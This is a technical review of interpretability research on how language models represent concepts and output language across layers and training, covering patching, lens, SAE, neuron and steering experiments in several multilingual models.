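Qian and Scherrer also checked the order on Belebele, a multilingual multiple-choice reading test. They chose questions that the model answers correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, and again patched the last position. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to chance for four options. They take the agreement between two different tasks as a sign that the change at layer 17 is a property of the model rather than of the task. However, the matched state may carry only the chosen letter. The shuffled donor does not rule this out, but the same-letter control in *Can you map it to English?* would.

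### The specific target language

When the good direction had a target other than English, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24 and was much less reliable. At best, patching switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a default English signal appears first, then the content, and only later the specific target language. They found the same order in two other models, at different relative depths:

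| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English | layer 16 (0.47) | layer 18 (0.56) | layer 13 (0.41) |
| Content | layer 17 (0.50) | layer 19 (0.59) | layer 14 (0.44) |
| Specific target language | layer 24 (0.71) | layer 28 (0.88) | layer 24 (0.75) |

The steps are less distinct in Llama, where the English effect builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13.

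The figures for the specific target language come from two pairs of closely related languages, where patching rarely worked. In Gemma, it worked for 12% of 148 sentences in one pair and 8% of 151 in the other, or about 18 and 12 outputs. The logit lens gives better support for layer 24. When Gemma translated English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5% to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When it translated into Nynorsk, English function words such as articles rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Neither translation was into English, so this temporary rise is good evidence that the readout is biased towards English.

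The term "English default" is slightly too narrow for the early signal. Qian and Scherrer also place other high-resource languages written in Latin script in the early group, apparently including German. If a patch at layers 15 to 17 can make the model write German, the state at that depth can specify a language other than the default.

### Sparse features and the language switch

Qian and Scherrer next asked whether a few SAE features account for these switches. For each layer they took the difference between the average good and bad states, *r*, and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features can reproduce:

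$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\,\|r - X\beta\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

The columns of *X* are the directions of the 50 features, and *β* holds the weights that best fit *r*. In Gemma, for the pairs with English as the good target, $R^2$ was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 and 0.54 at layers 15 and 16, and rose to 0.76 at layer 17. So the features describe the difference worst at the layers where adding it switches the output to English. Using 100 features raised $R^2$ at layer 15 only to 0.54.

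They then inspected features by hand, chose three to seven per layer that clearly belonged to the relevant languages, and added or removed them. The ordinary donors switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, but changing the features left the share of English outputs at its normal 0% to 5%, even at four times the usual strength. A more direct test would add the best-fitting combination of 50 features. This combination has an $R^2$ of about 0.5, and so a cosine of about 0.7 with the full English direction, so adding it might well have some effect.

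Closely related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features reproduced 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, yet none of the identified features changed the output language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a signal can have a sparse description without controlling the output from that position, and vice versa. The related languages are only weak evidence for sparse description without control, because even the complete matched state switched just 6% to 7% of outputs in this test, so the features could hardly have switched more. The last position still has some control over the language at this depth, since the ordinary donors could switch outputs to English at layer 24.

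A failed patch at one position doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. The Swedish signal could be spread over several positions or layers. Attention could also restore Nynorsk after the patch, because the word "Nynorsk" and five Nynorsk translations are still in the prompt. The same explanation could account for the weak effect of the Spanish neurons when the prompt named German. Patching in the Swedish state while blocking attention from the last position to the language name and the examples would test whether attention restores Nynorsk.

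The SAE results also depend on how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the hidden state. Qian and Scherrer measure this as 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the state's length. It was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama. Features failed to switch the language in Qwen too, but the failure means little with errors this large, and Qian and Scherrer did not run the test on Llama. Even in Gemma, part of the English signal could lie in what the dictionary leaves out, because an error of 10% of the state's length is twice the language component of 0.05 that made 花 the clear winner in the example above.

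### Early and late arrival of the language

In the word-translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues, the output language reached the last position before the concept did, at layers 12 to 16 of 32. Comparing similar languages removes much of the apparent conflict with the finding that a specific target language appears only at layer 24. The copied language in Dumas and colleagues' example was Italian, which, like English, is a high-resource language in Latin script. It arrived at a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.50, about where English does in the newer study, and in both cases the content followed. This comparison does not explain why Chinese, Russian and Swedish arrive so late.

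Neither script nor resource level alone explains why some languages came late. Chinese came late even though it is a high-resource language, and Swedish did too, even though it uses the Latin script. But Swedish replaced Nynorsk, which is much closer to it than Chinese is to Italian. The similarity between the new language and the one it replaces may therefore matter as much as the new language's script or resource level.

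The prompts may also contribute. Both studies used five solved examples, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. But Qian and Scherrer used whole sentences, which gave the model far more text in the original target language to attend to. They also intervened only while the model chose the first token of its answer. A Nynorsk sentence and its Swedish translation can both begin with "Det" (it), and after that token the model continues without intervention, still attending to a prompt full of Nynorsk. A patch could therefore have carried Swedish even though the output stayed in Nynorsk. Italian and Chinese words have no such overlap. Repeating the word-translation experiment on Gemma with Nynorsk and Swedish, using only words whose first tokens differ, would show whether the output language is really set at layer 24.

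Information about the output language could be present before the logit lens shows a rise in the probability of tokens in that language, because the lens detects little outside the token directions. The middle layers could encode that the output should be in Russian many layers before the model begins to favour Russian tokens.

### Right answers in the wrong language

If content and output language are partly separate, a model should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calls output in an unintended language "language confusion" and distinguishes cases that affect a whole response, a line or a single word. *OLA* (2026) notes that machine translation researchers knew a version of this problem as off-target translation, and that many prompts never specify the output language, so the model has to infer it from context.

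A single irrelevant sentence can change the script a model answers in. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, although the sentence told the model to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 58% of its answers in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Of these, 148 were answers to questions it had got right without the Hindi sentence, and 120 were still correct. This is consistent with a separation between content and language, but some of the answers were names like "Colombia", which only need a different spelling. Llama-3.2-3B, which has the same tokenizer, switched script in only 1.2% of its answers, so tokenization alone cannot be the cause.

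*LinguaMap* found a more extreme case in Qwen-3-32B. On multiple-choice exam questions written entirely in Spanish, the model answered 76% correctly but wrote only 0.3% of its responses in Spanish. On Arabic questions, it wrote 48% of its responses in Arabic but answered only 6% correctly. The logit lens showed the target language overtaking English only after layer 55 of 64. That is a relative depth of 0.86, close to the 0.88 for the target language in Qwen3.5-9B. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, this late shift to the target language failed.

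Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, describe a similar failure in Llama3-8B. With the tuned lens, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the response came out in the right language. In the last few layers, the target language overtook English only in the successful cases. They conclude that a failed transition in these layers causes the confusion. But any lens has to agree with the model's output at the end, so an English readout there is partly expected whenever the model answers in English. The middle layers leaned towards English in both groups, which is more informative because it means that an English lean doesn't by itself lead to an English answer.

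A single token can determine the language of much of the text after it. Nie and colleagues located the first token in the wrong language and replaced it with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model produced. This raised the share of responses with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. They also report that editing 100 neurons, mostly in the last layers, greatly reduces wrong-language output. However, their search favours late neurons because it scores each neuron by its immediate effect on the output token and misses effects that pass through later layers.

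*LinguaMap* tested the role of the last layers by training only those. For Qwen-3-32B, these were the last two or three layers (the paper's main text and appendix differ), with about 1.5 billion parameters. The training set consisted of exam questions on business subjects with worked answers in the language of the question. On other subjects, with English instructions and questions in five other languages, the results were:

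| Layers trained | Responses in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| all | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| a random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| the last few | 99.6% | 74.4% |

Training a few late layers is an efficient way to restore the output language. Training randomly selected layers worked almost as well on this test, so the last layers are not the only place where training can change the language, but training the last layers preserves the model's ability to answer the questions. It is unclear why training the random selection damaged that ability so much, and training a block of adjacent middle layers would be a fairer comparison. *LinguaMap* also reports that the similarity between languages in the middle layers survived the training. This follows from the design, since frozen layers that receive the same prompt produce the same hidden states regardless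 of changes to later layers.

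## How training data and training time shape the shared space

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. A large enough network could do this with a separate set of concepts for every language, so the sharing needs an explanation. Researchers have proposed four causes, which make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | How it would bring languages together | Prediction |
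|---|---|---|
| Overlapping tokens | strings like "Paris" start from the same embedding in several languages and link the words around them | little sharing between languages with no tokens in common |
| Parallel text | a translation is easier to predict if the model matches it with the original | less sharing if unrelated text replaces the translations |
| Limited capacity | one set of concepts takes up less room than many | separate concepts at first, which merge later in training |
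| Common structure in the world | flowers grow, wilt and stand in vases in every language's texts | similar arrangements even in models that each learn one language alone |

Models that each learn a single language provide the clearest test of whether common structure produces similar representations. They share no parameters or embeddings and see no translations, so only common structure would explain a resemblance between them. Overlapping tokens seem to be a minor cause of the shared space, since removing them lowered the accuracy of Wu, Conneau and colleagues' bilingual models by only 1.1 points.

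### Concept neurons in BLOOM

If limited capacity pushes a model to share representations across languages, sharing should increase during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, using saved checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers. They first trained a classifier to identify a token's language from its hidden state. At training step 1,000, the classifier did well at every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered.

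They then looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", they took 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them all. To score a neuron, they ranked the sentences by how strongly it responds and computed the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{k\,:\,b_k=1} \frac{\text{concept sentences among the top } k}{k}$$

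Here $b_k = 1$ if the sentence at rank *k* contains the concept, and $N^+$ is the number of such sentences. If three earthquake sentences exist and rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.92. For each concept, Riemenschneider and Frank compared the 500 highest-scoring neurons in one language with those in another.

The overlap grew during training until any two languages shared roughly 83 of 500 concept neurons. Most of the growth was in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also contained many concept neurons, but these overlapped much less across languages, probably because they respond to particular word pieces. BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends. The overlap between neuron lists for different concepts would be a useful baseline, since some neurons may respond to anything newsworthy.

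Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 Spanish "earthquake" neurons to their typical values on earthquake sentences and had the model generate text without a prompt. At training step 10,000, intervening on neurons chosen this way from Spanish text mostly produced Spanish. At step 400,000, it mostly produced English, still about the chosen concept. By then the neurons conveyed the topic without determining the language, and the model defaulted to a high-resource one.

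This order fits the capacity explanation, but a model with unlimited capacity might show it too, if it needs a lot of text to learn that "terremoto" and "earthquake" appear in matching contexts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training models of several sizes on the same text. If limited capacity causes sharing, the smaller models should show more of it. The evidence on size is mixed. Riemenschneider and Frank cite a 2020 observation by Dufter and Schütze that too many parameters can make a model less multilingual, but Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of two models.

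### Concept patching at 26 checkpoints

Körner and colleagues applied their patching method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B and found that averaged concepts already worked well in early checkpoints. At first, states from the English copying prompt worked best for English answers, but the averages worked nearly as well. The researchers infer that language-specific concept spaces do not exist for long before shared ones form.

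This seems to contradict the BLOOM results, but the two studies may describe different periods of training. BLOOM still wrote in the language of the chosen neurons at step 10,000, which is 2.5% of the way to step 400,000. If EuroLLM's checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are about 4% of its training apart, so a similar stage could have ended before the first checkpoint. Patching is also uninformative while a model can barely translate, because accuracy is low with or without it.

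Native speakers labelled the patched answers. Among answers that were neither the expected word nor a synonym, more were partly right, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong. The averaged states therefore carried part of the meaning before they could produce the exact word.

EuroLLM's developers changed the training data for the last 0.4 trillion of its 4 trillion tokens. Translation then improved most for languages with less training data, such as Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Under patching, the share of exact translations rose while the share of synonyms stayed stable. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new parallel data helped, because it linked many languages directly to each other and not only to English. Other changes to the data could also have contributed. The developers cut web text from 77% to 46.6% of the data, raised high-quality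 text such as books and Wikipedia from 9% to 34.4%, and reduced English from 50% to 32.5%.

### Parallel text and the dominant language

Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, isolated the effect of parallel text. They started with OLMo 2 7B, an English model trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it further on ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese. They trained one version on ordinary text in these languages, another only on sentences paired with their English translations, and a third on the same English sentences with the translations replaced by unrelated text. To limit forgetting, a quarter of the data in every version was English text similar to OLMo 2's original training data.

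| Further training | From English (BLEU) | Into English (BLEU) | Sentence inference | Paraphrase detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary text | 24.2 | 30.2 | 45.7% | 60.1% |
| true translations | 31.1 | 38.0 | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| English with unrelated text | 22.0 | 23.2 | 46.1% | 62.5% |

BLEU scores the overlap between a translation and a reference translation from 0 to 100. The comparison with unrelated text shows that real translations cause the gain in translation quality. The comparison is weaker evidence about the shared space, because the model was trained on sentence pairs much like those in the test. If parallel text had made the representations more compatible in general, sentence inference should have improved too, but only paraphrase detection did, and that test covered just English and Chinese. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*,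 as its title indicates, also casts doubt on how much such text contributes.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the version trained on true translations kept a stronger English readout in the late layers, which they take as a possible sign of better transfer between languages. A simpler explanation is that this version was trained on more English. By their token counts, English made up about half of its further training, compared with roughly a quarter for the version trained on ordinary text. The third version has the same English sentences as the second, so applying the logit lens to it would distinguish between the two explanations.

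Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese tokens already suggested that the middle layers favour the main training language. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also cites Zhong and colleagues' study of models trained mainly on English or Japanese as support for a concept space centred on the main training language. But a model doesn't need a dominant language to develop shared features. Features common to several languages also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of four languages, none of them English.

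### Shared neurons across model generations

Chen and colleagues compared 20 open models from successive generations of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They counted a neuron (here a row or column of a parameter matrix) as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on text in that language. They called neurons related to all six tested languages "shared" and a language's other related neurons "exclusive". The second label is misleading because, under the formal definition, a neuron related to five of the six languages still counts as exclusive.

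From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose along with the models' scores on multilingual tests. Within groups of similar models, the correlation between the two averaged 0.92, but the groups are small. To compare how much the two kinds of neuron matter, Chen and colleagues measured how much perplexity rises per neuron removed:

$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \mathrm{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

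In Qwen1.5, shared and unshared neurons mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing unshared ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this change as the emergence of abstract thought that is independent of language.

The result is consistent with the model relying increasingly on shared neurons, but those neurons need not represent concepts. A neuron that matters for text in six languages may do something all text requires, such as keeping hidden states at a normal size. Switching off Type-1 transfer neurons in LLaMA3-8B left the same ambiguity, because the model then produced gibberish in every language tested. It would help to test whether removing the shared neurons harms predictions on source code or random strings just as much as on text in those languages.

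As a further test, they trained only selected neurons of three Llama models on ordinary text and measured the change on school mathematics problems in five languages. They expected shared neurons to have little left to learn in the most mature model, where training the exclusive neurons raised the average score by 4.0 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, training shared neurons raised the average by 5.7 points, and training exclusive neurons raised it by 3.6. However, the scores are noisy. Training randomly chosen neurons in the 3B model raised its German score by 6.0 points but its average by only 0.7.

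### Models that learn one language alone

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that neural networks converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of a deeper reality. The hypothesis implies that a French model and a Chinese model should grow similar because their training texts describe the same world.

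Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with the Goldfish models, small networks each trained on a single language. The main comparison used nine languages (36 pairs), with about 1,000 megabytes of text per language. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training texts. For parallel sentences, the last-layer CKA averaged 0.72 or 0.78, depending on how they combined the tokens, compared with 0.15 or 0.17 after they shuffled the sentences of one language. For individual words matched across translations, CKA was much lower, at 0.38, but still well above the shuffled baseline of 0.03.

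The similarity was 0.81 between English and French and 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic. Across all pairs, it fell as the syntactic distance between the languages grew (rank correlation −0.64), and better models were more alike. It also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on more text were also larger. Five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups showed the same pattern, with an average of 0.71 against 0.18.

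To go beyond similarity scores, Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation *W* from one model's space into the other's:

$$W^{\star} = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\; \|XW - Y\|_F^2$$

Matching rows of *X* and *Y* hold the two models' vectors for a sentence and its translation. After the rotation, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation for 88.7% of new sentences, up from 0.2% before. With mappings that could also stretch the space, the figure was only about 81%.

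Zhou and colleagues then patched hidden states from one model into another. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", rotated the hidden states for the country's name, and inserted them into the German model's run on a prompt about another country. The capital of the inserted country became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted states came from the German model itself. Across all five target languages, rotated states raised the probability in 66% to 85% of cases, while random states did so in about 50%. The measure counts any increase in probability, even from 0.1% to 0.2%, although Zhou and colleagues describe the result as flipping the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the rotated states carry usable information, but it does not show that the German model went on to name the inserted country's capital.

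Common structure is therefore enough to produce similar arrangements without joint training, but it doesn't explain why a multilingual model uses the same directions for different languages. Without the rotation, inserting the English states made the right capital less probable more often than not, but in the patching experiments on multilingual models, states from several languages worked together with no rotation.

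### From similar arrangements to common directions

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) studied this missing step in a model small enough for them to specify everything it learns. The model, a one-layer network, learns arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages that share no tokens. Both languages describe the same numbers, but no example connects one language to the other.

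Arithmetic modulo 5, where counting returns to 0 after 4, shows why this is hard. Suppose we double every number in one language, so that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 1 and 3. The equation 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true, and so does every other sum. A model can therefore add perfectly in both languages while treating one language's 1 like the other's 2. The network in the study also has separate parameters for inputs and answers, so it can shift them as well:

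$$(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a+b) + 2\delta$$

With 112 possible values of *k* and 113 of *δ*, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep every sum correct. In subtraction, the shifts cancel, so the answer 0 stays 0, but the other answers can still change places. Adding an operation that picks the larger of two numbers leaves only the original labels. In the doubled version, for example, max(1, 3) = 3 would become max(2, 1) = 1, which is false.

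The researchers trained 20 models for each set of operations. They compared the hidden states for the same answer in both languages, after subtracting each language's average. They also trained a classifier in one language to recognise whether a result is 0, or whether it is 1, and tested it in the other language. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Operations | Cosine for answer 0 | Cosine for other answers | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
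|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| subtraction | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| addition and subtraction | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| addition and maximum | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

Learning addition twice, as two separate tasks, did not align the numbers, so the improvement with the maximum operation doesn't come from extra training examples alone. With addition only, the two languages still used almost the same eight-dimensional subspace for their answers, and removing one language's subspace reduced accuracy in the other by 99 points. A shared network can therefore use a common subspace for two languages without aligning their individual concepts, which is a problem for any explanation based on capacity alone.

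The cosine overstates the alignment with the maximum operation. Reading a state from one language with the other language's output tokens gave the right number only 12.5% of the time. If the model places numbers partly in order of size, the states for 56 and 57 point in similar directions, so a high cosine does not guarantee that two states represent the same number.

Real text contains far more relations than this arithmetic, as well as shared tokens, translations and passages that mix languages. Riemenschneider and Frank present relations as one source of alignment, independent of the others. Their explanation also predicts that rare concepts will be shared less across languages, because the training text provides little evidence of how they relate to other concepts, particularly in languages with little text.

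### What a second language does to English

If languages share parameters, learning one can change another. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, measured this with 40 models of 310 million parameters, some trained only on English and others on English plus one of eight languages. They aligned each pair of models with a rotation fitted to 3,000 common English words. They then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white to red, and averaged the differences between the two models:

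$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\langle x_w^a, u_i^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, u_i^b\rangle\right|$$

Here $x_w$ is the vector for concept *w* from the set *C*, $u_i$ is the direction of contrast *i*, and *a* and *b* are the two models. They then subtracted from this quantity the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values.

The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline, and this excess was largest in the middle layers. When both models had seen the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with the same English documents and 0.18 with different ones. When both had trained for the same total time, it was 0.53 and 0.32, but the bilingual model had then seen only half as much English. The excess was present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps. The same concept could move towards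 opposite ends of a contrast depending on the model's second language.

The shift does not reorganise English. Mukherjee and colleagues found that each concept's 25 nearest neighbours differed only slightly more than between English-only models, by 0.015 for hidden states and 0.029 for token embeddings. The experiment can't show whether the meanings of the second language's words cause the shift, or whether any additional material competing for the same parameters would cause it too. A second "language" made by replacing every English token with an arbitrary new one would test this, since it would keep English meanings but share no tokens with English. The researchers trained each bilingual condition from only one random starting point and did not test whether the shift changes what the models write.

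### Low-resource and distant languages

Languages with little text are not necessarily hard to align. Zhou and colleagues also compared the English Goldfish model with models for Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic, each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The difference in CKA between parallel and shuffled sentences was 0.39 to 0.58 in the last layer, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. Amharic had the smallest difference in the middle layer, mainly because even its shuffled sentences had a CKA of 0.41. Given enough text, models of these languages develop much of the same structure as the English model. For these four languages, Zhou and colleagues tested only similarity, without rotations or patching.

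Similarity to a better-supported language matters more for a low-resource language, which has only a small share of the training data. EuroLLM's training data contained neither Cantonese nor Welsh. The model still translated Cantonese fairly well, especially to and from Mandarin, but mostly failed on Welsh. In BLOOM, concept neurons overlapped more among languages written in the Latin alphabet, and between related languages in the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi. Script explains only part of this overlap, because the Dravidian languages Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam also overlapped strongly, although each has its own script.

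Several results trace part of the gap to the step where the model turns a concept into a word. When Körner and colleagues supplied EuroLLM with an averaged concept representation, the input language mattered much less than in ordinary translation, but the output language still mattered. Patching improved English answers most, Chinese answers less and Russian answers least, roughly in line with each language's share of the training data. Activating concept neurons found with Swahili text never made BLOOM produce Swahili.

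Parallel training left a similar imbalance in Burmese. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, it raised the BLEU score for Burmese-to-English translation from 10.9 to 22.4, but the English-to-Burmese score only from 5.3 to 9.3. Scores for different output languages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on how the text is divided into words. Indonesian, with seven times as many sentence pairs, scored 49.5 in both directions.

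## Which directions persist from layer to layer

In the last layers, as a model turns the concept of a flower into a word such as 花, its hidden states for different languages move apart. The model may have discarded the shared concept by then, or it may have kept the concept and added language-specific information. Similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities because they compare whole hidden states rather than individual directions.

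### Three meanings of persistence

Suppose that a unit vector *v* represents a property at layer *j*. The claim that this direction persists until layer *k* could mean three things:

- Geometric persistence: if we compute the property's direction afresh at layer *k*, we get nearly the same vector.
- Readable persistence: the component of the hidden state along *v* still separates inputs that have the property from inputs that don't.
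- Causal persistence: changing that component at layer *k* still changes the output in the expected way.

Readable persistence is the default in a residual stream, because each layer adds its output $f_i$ to what is already there:

$$v \cdot h^{(k)} = v \cdot h^{(j)} + \sum_{i=j+1}^{k} v \cdot f_i$$

The component along *v* changes only if some layer writes along *v*, but the freshly computed direction can also change when layers write along other axes. Suppose that at layer 10 the average state for texts about flowers differs from the average for other texts by (3, 0). If later layers add a difference of 4 along a new axis, the total becomes (3, 4), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the original direction. The difference along the original direction is still 3 and separates the texts as well as before. Whether it still affects the output depends on which axis the remaining layers use.

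The three-stage hypothesis makes different predictions for different kinds of direction:

| Direction | Geometric | Readable | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept | stable in the middle layers | in all languages through the middle layers, possibly to the end | strongest before the model has chosen a word |
| language | may differ between early and late layers | at most depths, less clearly where languages converge | strongest before the last layers have committed to one language's words |
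| output token | constant, because the unembedding defines it | mainly in late layers, though English tokens may appear earlier | most direct at the last layer, where it sets the token's score |

The language row allows for a change of direction because early layers have to represent the input language and late layers the output language. In a translation from French into Chinese, the representations of the two languages could be two ends of one axis or two unrelated directions.

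### How states can diverge while the concept stays

Take a sentence and its translation whose hidden states share a component of 3 along a concept direction *c*. Each also has a component of 1 along its own language direction, perpendicular to everything else. Both states have length √10, so

$$\cos = \frac{3 \times 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.90$$

The late layers then add a token vector of length 6 to each state, perpendicular to the other components and to the other sentence's token vector. The dot product is still 9, but each squared length grows from 10 to 46:

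$$\cos = \frac{9}{46} \approx 0.20$$

The two states have diverged, although neither has lost any of its concept component. Mean-centring would not help, because the token vectors vary from sentence to sentence. Subtracting the language components also gives 0.20 (9/45).

The concept's share of the normalised state falls from 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 to 3/√46 ≈ 0.44. Since models rescale a state before each layer processes it, the concept reaches later layers at less than half its former strength. The concept direction may also no longer affect the next word, even though it stays readable through the last layer. For example, if the token vector points towards 花, replacing the flower component with one for mountains leaves the token vector in place, and the model still writes 花.

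A measurement in two real models is consistent with this account. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the average cosine in Qwen2.5-0.5B drops to 0.37 in the last layer. In LaBSE, an encoder that produces sentence vectors instead of text, it rises from 0.63 in the first layer to 0.76 in the middle and stays at 0.75 in the last. LaBSE does not predict a next word, so adding token vectors would serve no purpose. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the paper suggests that task-specific tuning or more fragmented representations may explain the drop in Qwen. The token vectors in the example are also deliberately large. In Llama-2-70B, token energy rose only to about 30% in the last layers, so other language-specific material probably contributes to the divergence there.

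Late layers can also remove a concept or move it to another direction. Suppose that, besides adding the token vectors, they subtract 3*c* from both states, or subtract 3*c* and add 3*c′*, where *c′* is a new perpendicular direction:

| Change to the concept | Cosine of the translations | Component along *c* | Where the concept is |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 3 | along *c* |
| cancelled | 0 | 0 | gone |
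| rotated | 0.20 | 0 | along *c′* |

The cosine is the same whether the concept keeps its direction or moves to a perpendicular one. A probe trained in the middle layers would detect the concept only if it kept its direction.

High similarity between hidden states in successive layers doesn't show that a concept keeps the same direction. If a state changes from (20, 3, 0) to (20, 0, 3), where the first component is constant and the other two represent the concept, the concept has moved to a perpendicular direction. The cosine between the two states is still 0.98 because the constant component is so large. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used a single dictionary of features for all layers and found that adjacent hidden states were similar, yet on individual prompts far more features than expected were active at only one layer.

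### Figurative language across six languages

Steering tests whether a vector added at one layer has a causal effect that persists to the output. If a vector computed from German text also steers the model on English text, the two languages must share at least part of what it represents. Schut and colleagues used vectors for simple topics, so their experiments don't show whether properties more closely tied to a language's own expressions behave the same way.

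In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each language and figure of speech, they subtracted the average state for literal image captions from the average state for up to 500 figurative examples. They added the resulting direction to every token of a prompt that asked the model to continue a literal caption but did not mention style. They did this at one layer per model, 40% to 55% of the way through the network. Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 outputs.

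In 408 comparisons across four models, a direction from another language raised the average share of figurative outputs from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically significant increase in 233 comparisons and a significant decrease in six. The average increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

To find out which part of a direction does the work, Liu and colleagues split each language's own direction *v* in two. They averaged the directions for the same figure of speech from the other languages, rescaled the average to a unit vector *m*, and removed the part of *v* that lies along it:

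$$r = \frac{v - (v \cdot m)\,m}{\|v - (v \cdot m)\,m\|}$$

They then steered with *v*, *m* and the remainder *r* at equal strength. For Qwen3-8B, the share of figurative outputs was:

| Output language | Unsteered | Own direction | Mean of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |
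| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Over all four models, the mean direction did at least as well as the language's own in 15 of 24 averages, and the remainder did worse in all 24. This is good evidence that the languages' directions share a component. But in Chinese and Italian, the remainder still keeps about three quarters of the gain. The comparison somewhat favors the remainder, because rescaling amplifies it. If *v* has a cosine of 0.8 with *m*, for example, the remainder has a length of 0.6, and rescaling increases that by two thirds.

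The shared part is also less specific than it looks. Liu and colleagues repeated the test for English and Chinese outputs, using an average over the other figures of speech. This raised the figurative share from 16.1% to 22.8%, compared with 25.3% for the matching average. A direction built without any metaphors therefore gives much of the effect of a metaphor direction, perhaps because all the directions contrast lively writing with flat captions. A small pilot with 50 pairs of sentences per language, each pair expressing the same thing with and without a metaphor, reduces this concern for metaphor. The Chinese direction from these pairs raised the share of metaphors in English outputs from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised it in Chinese outputs from 49% to 83%.

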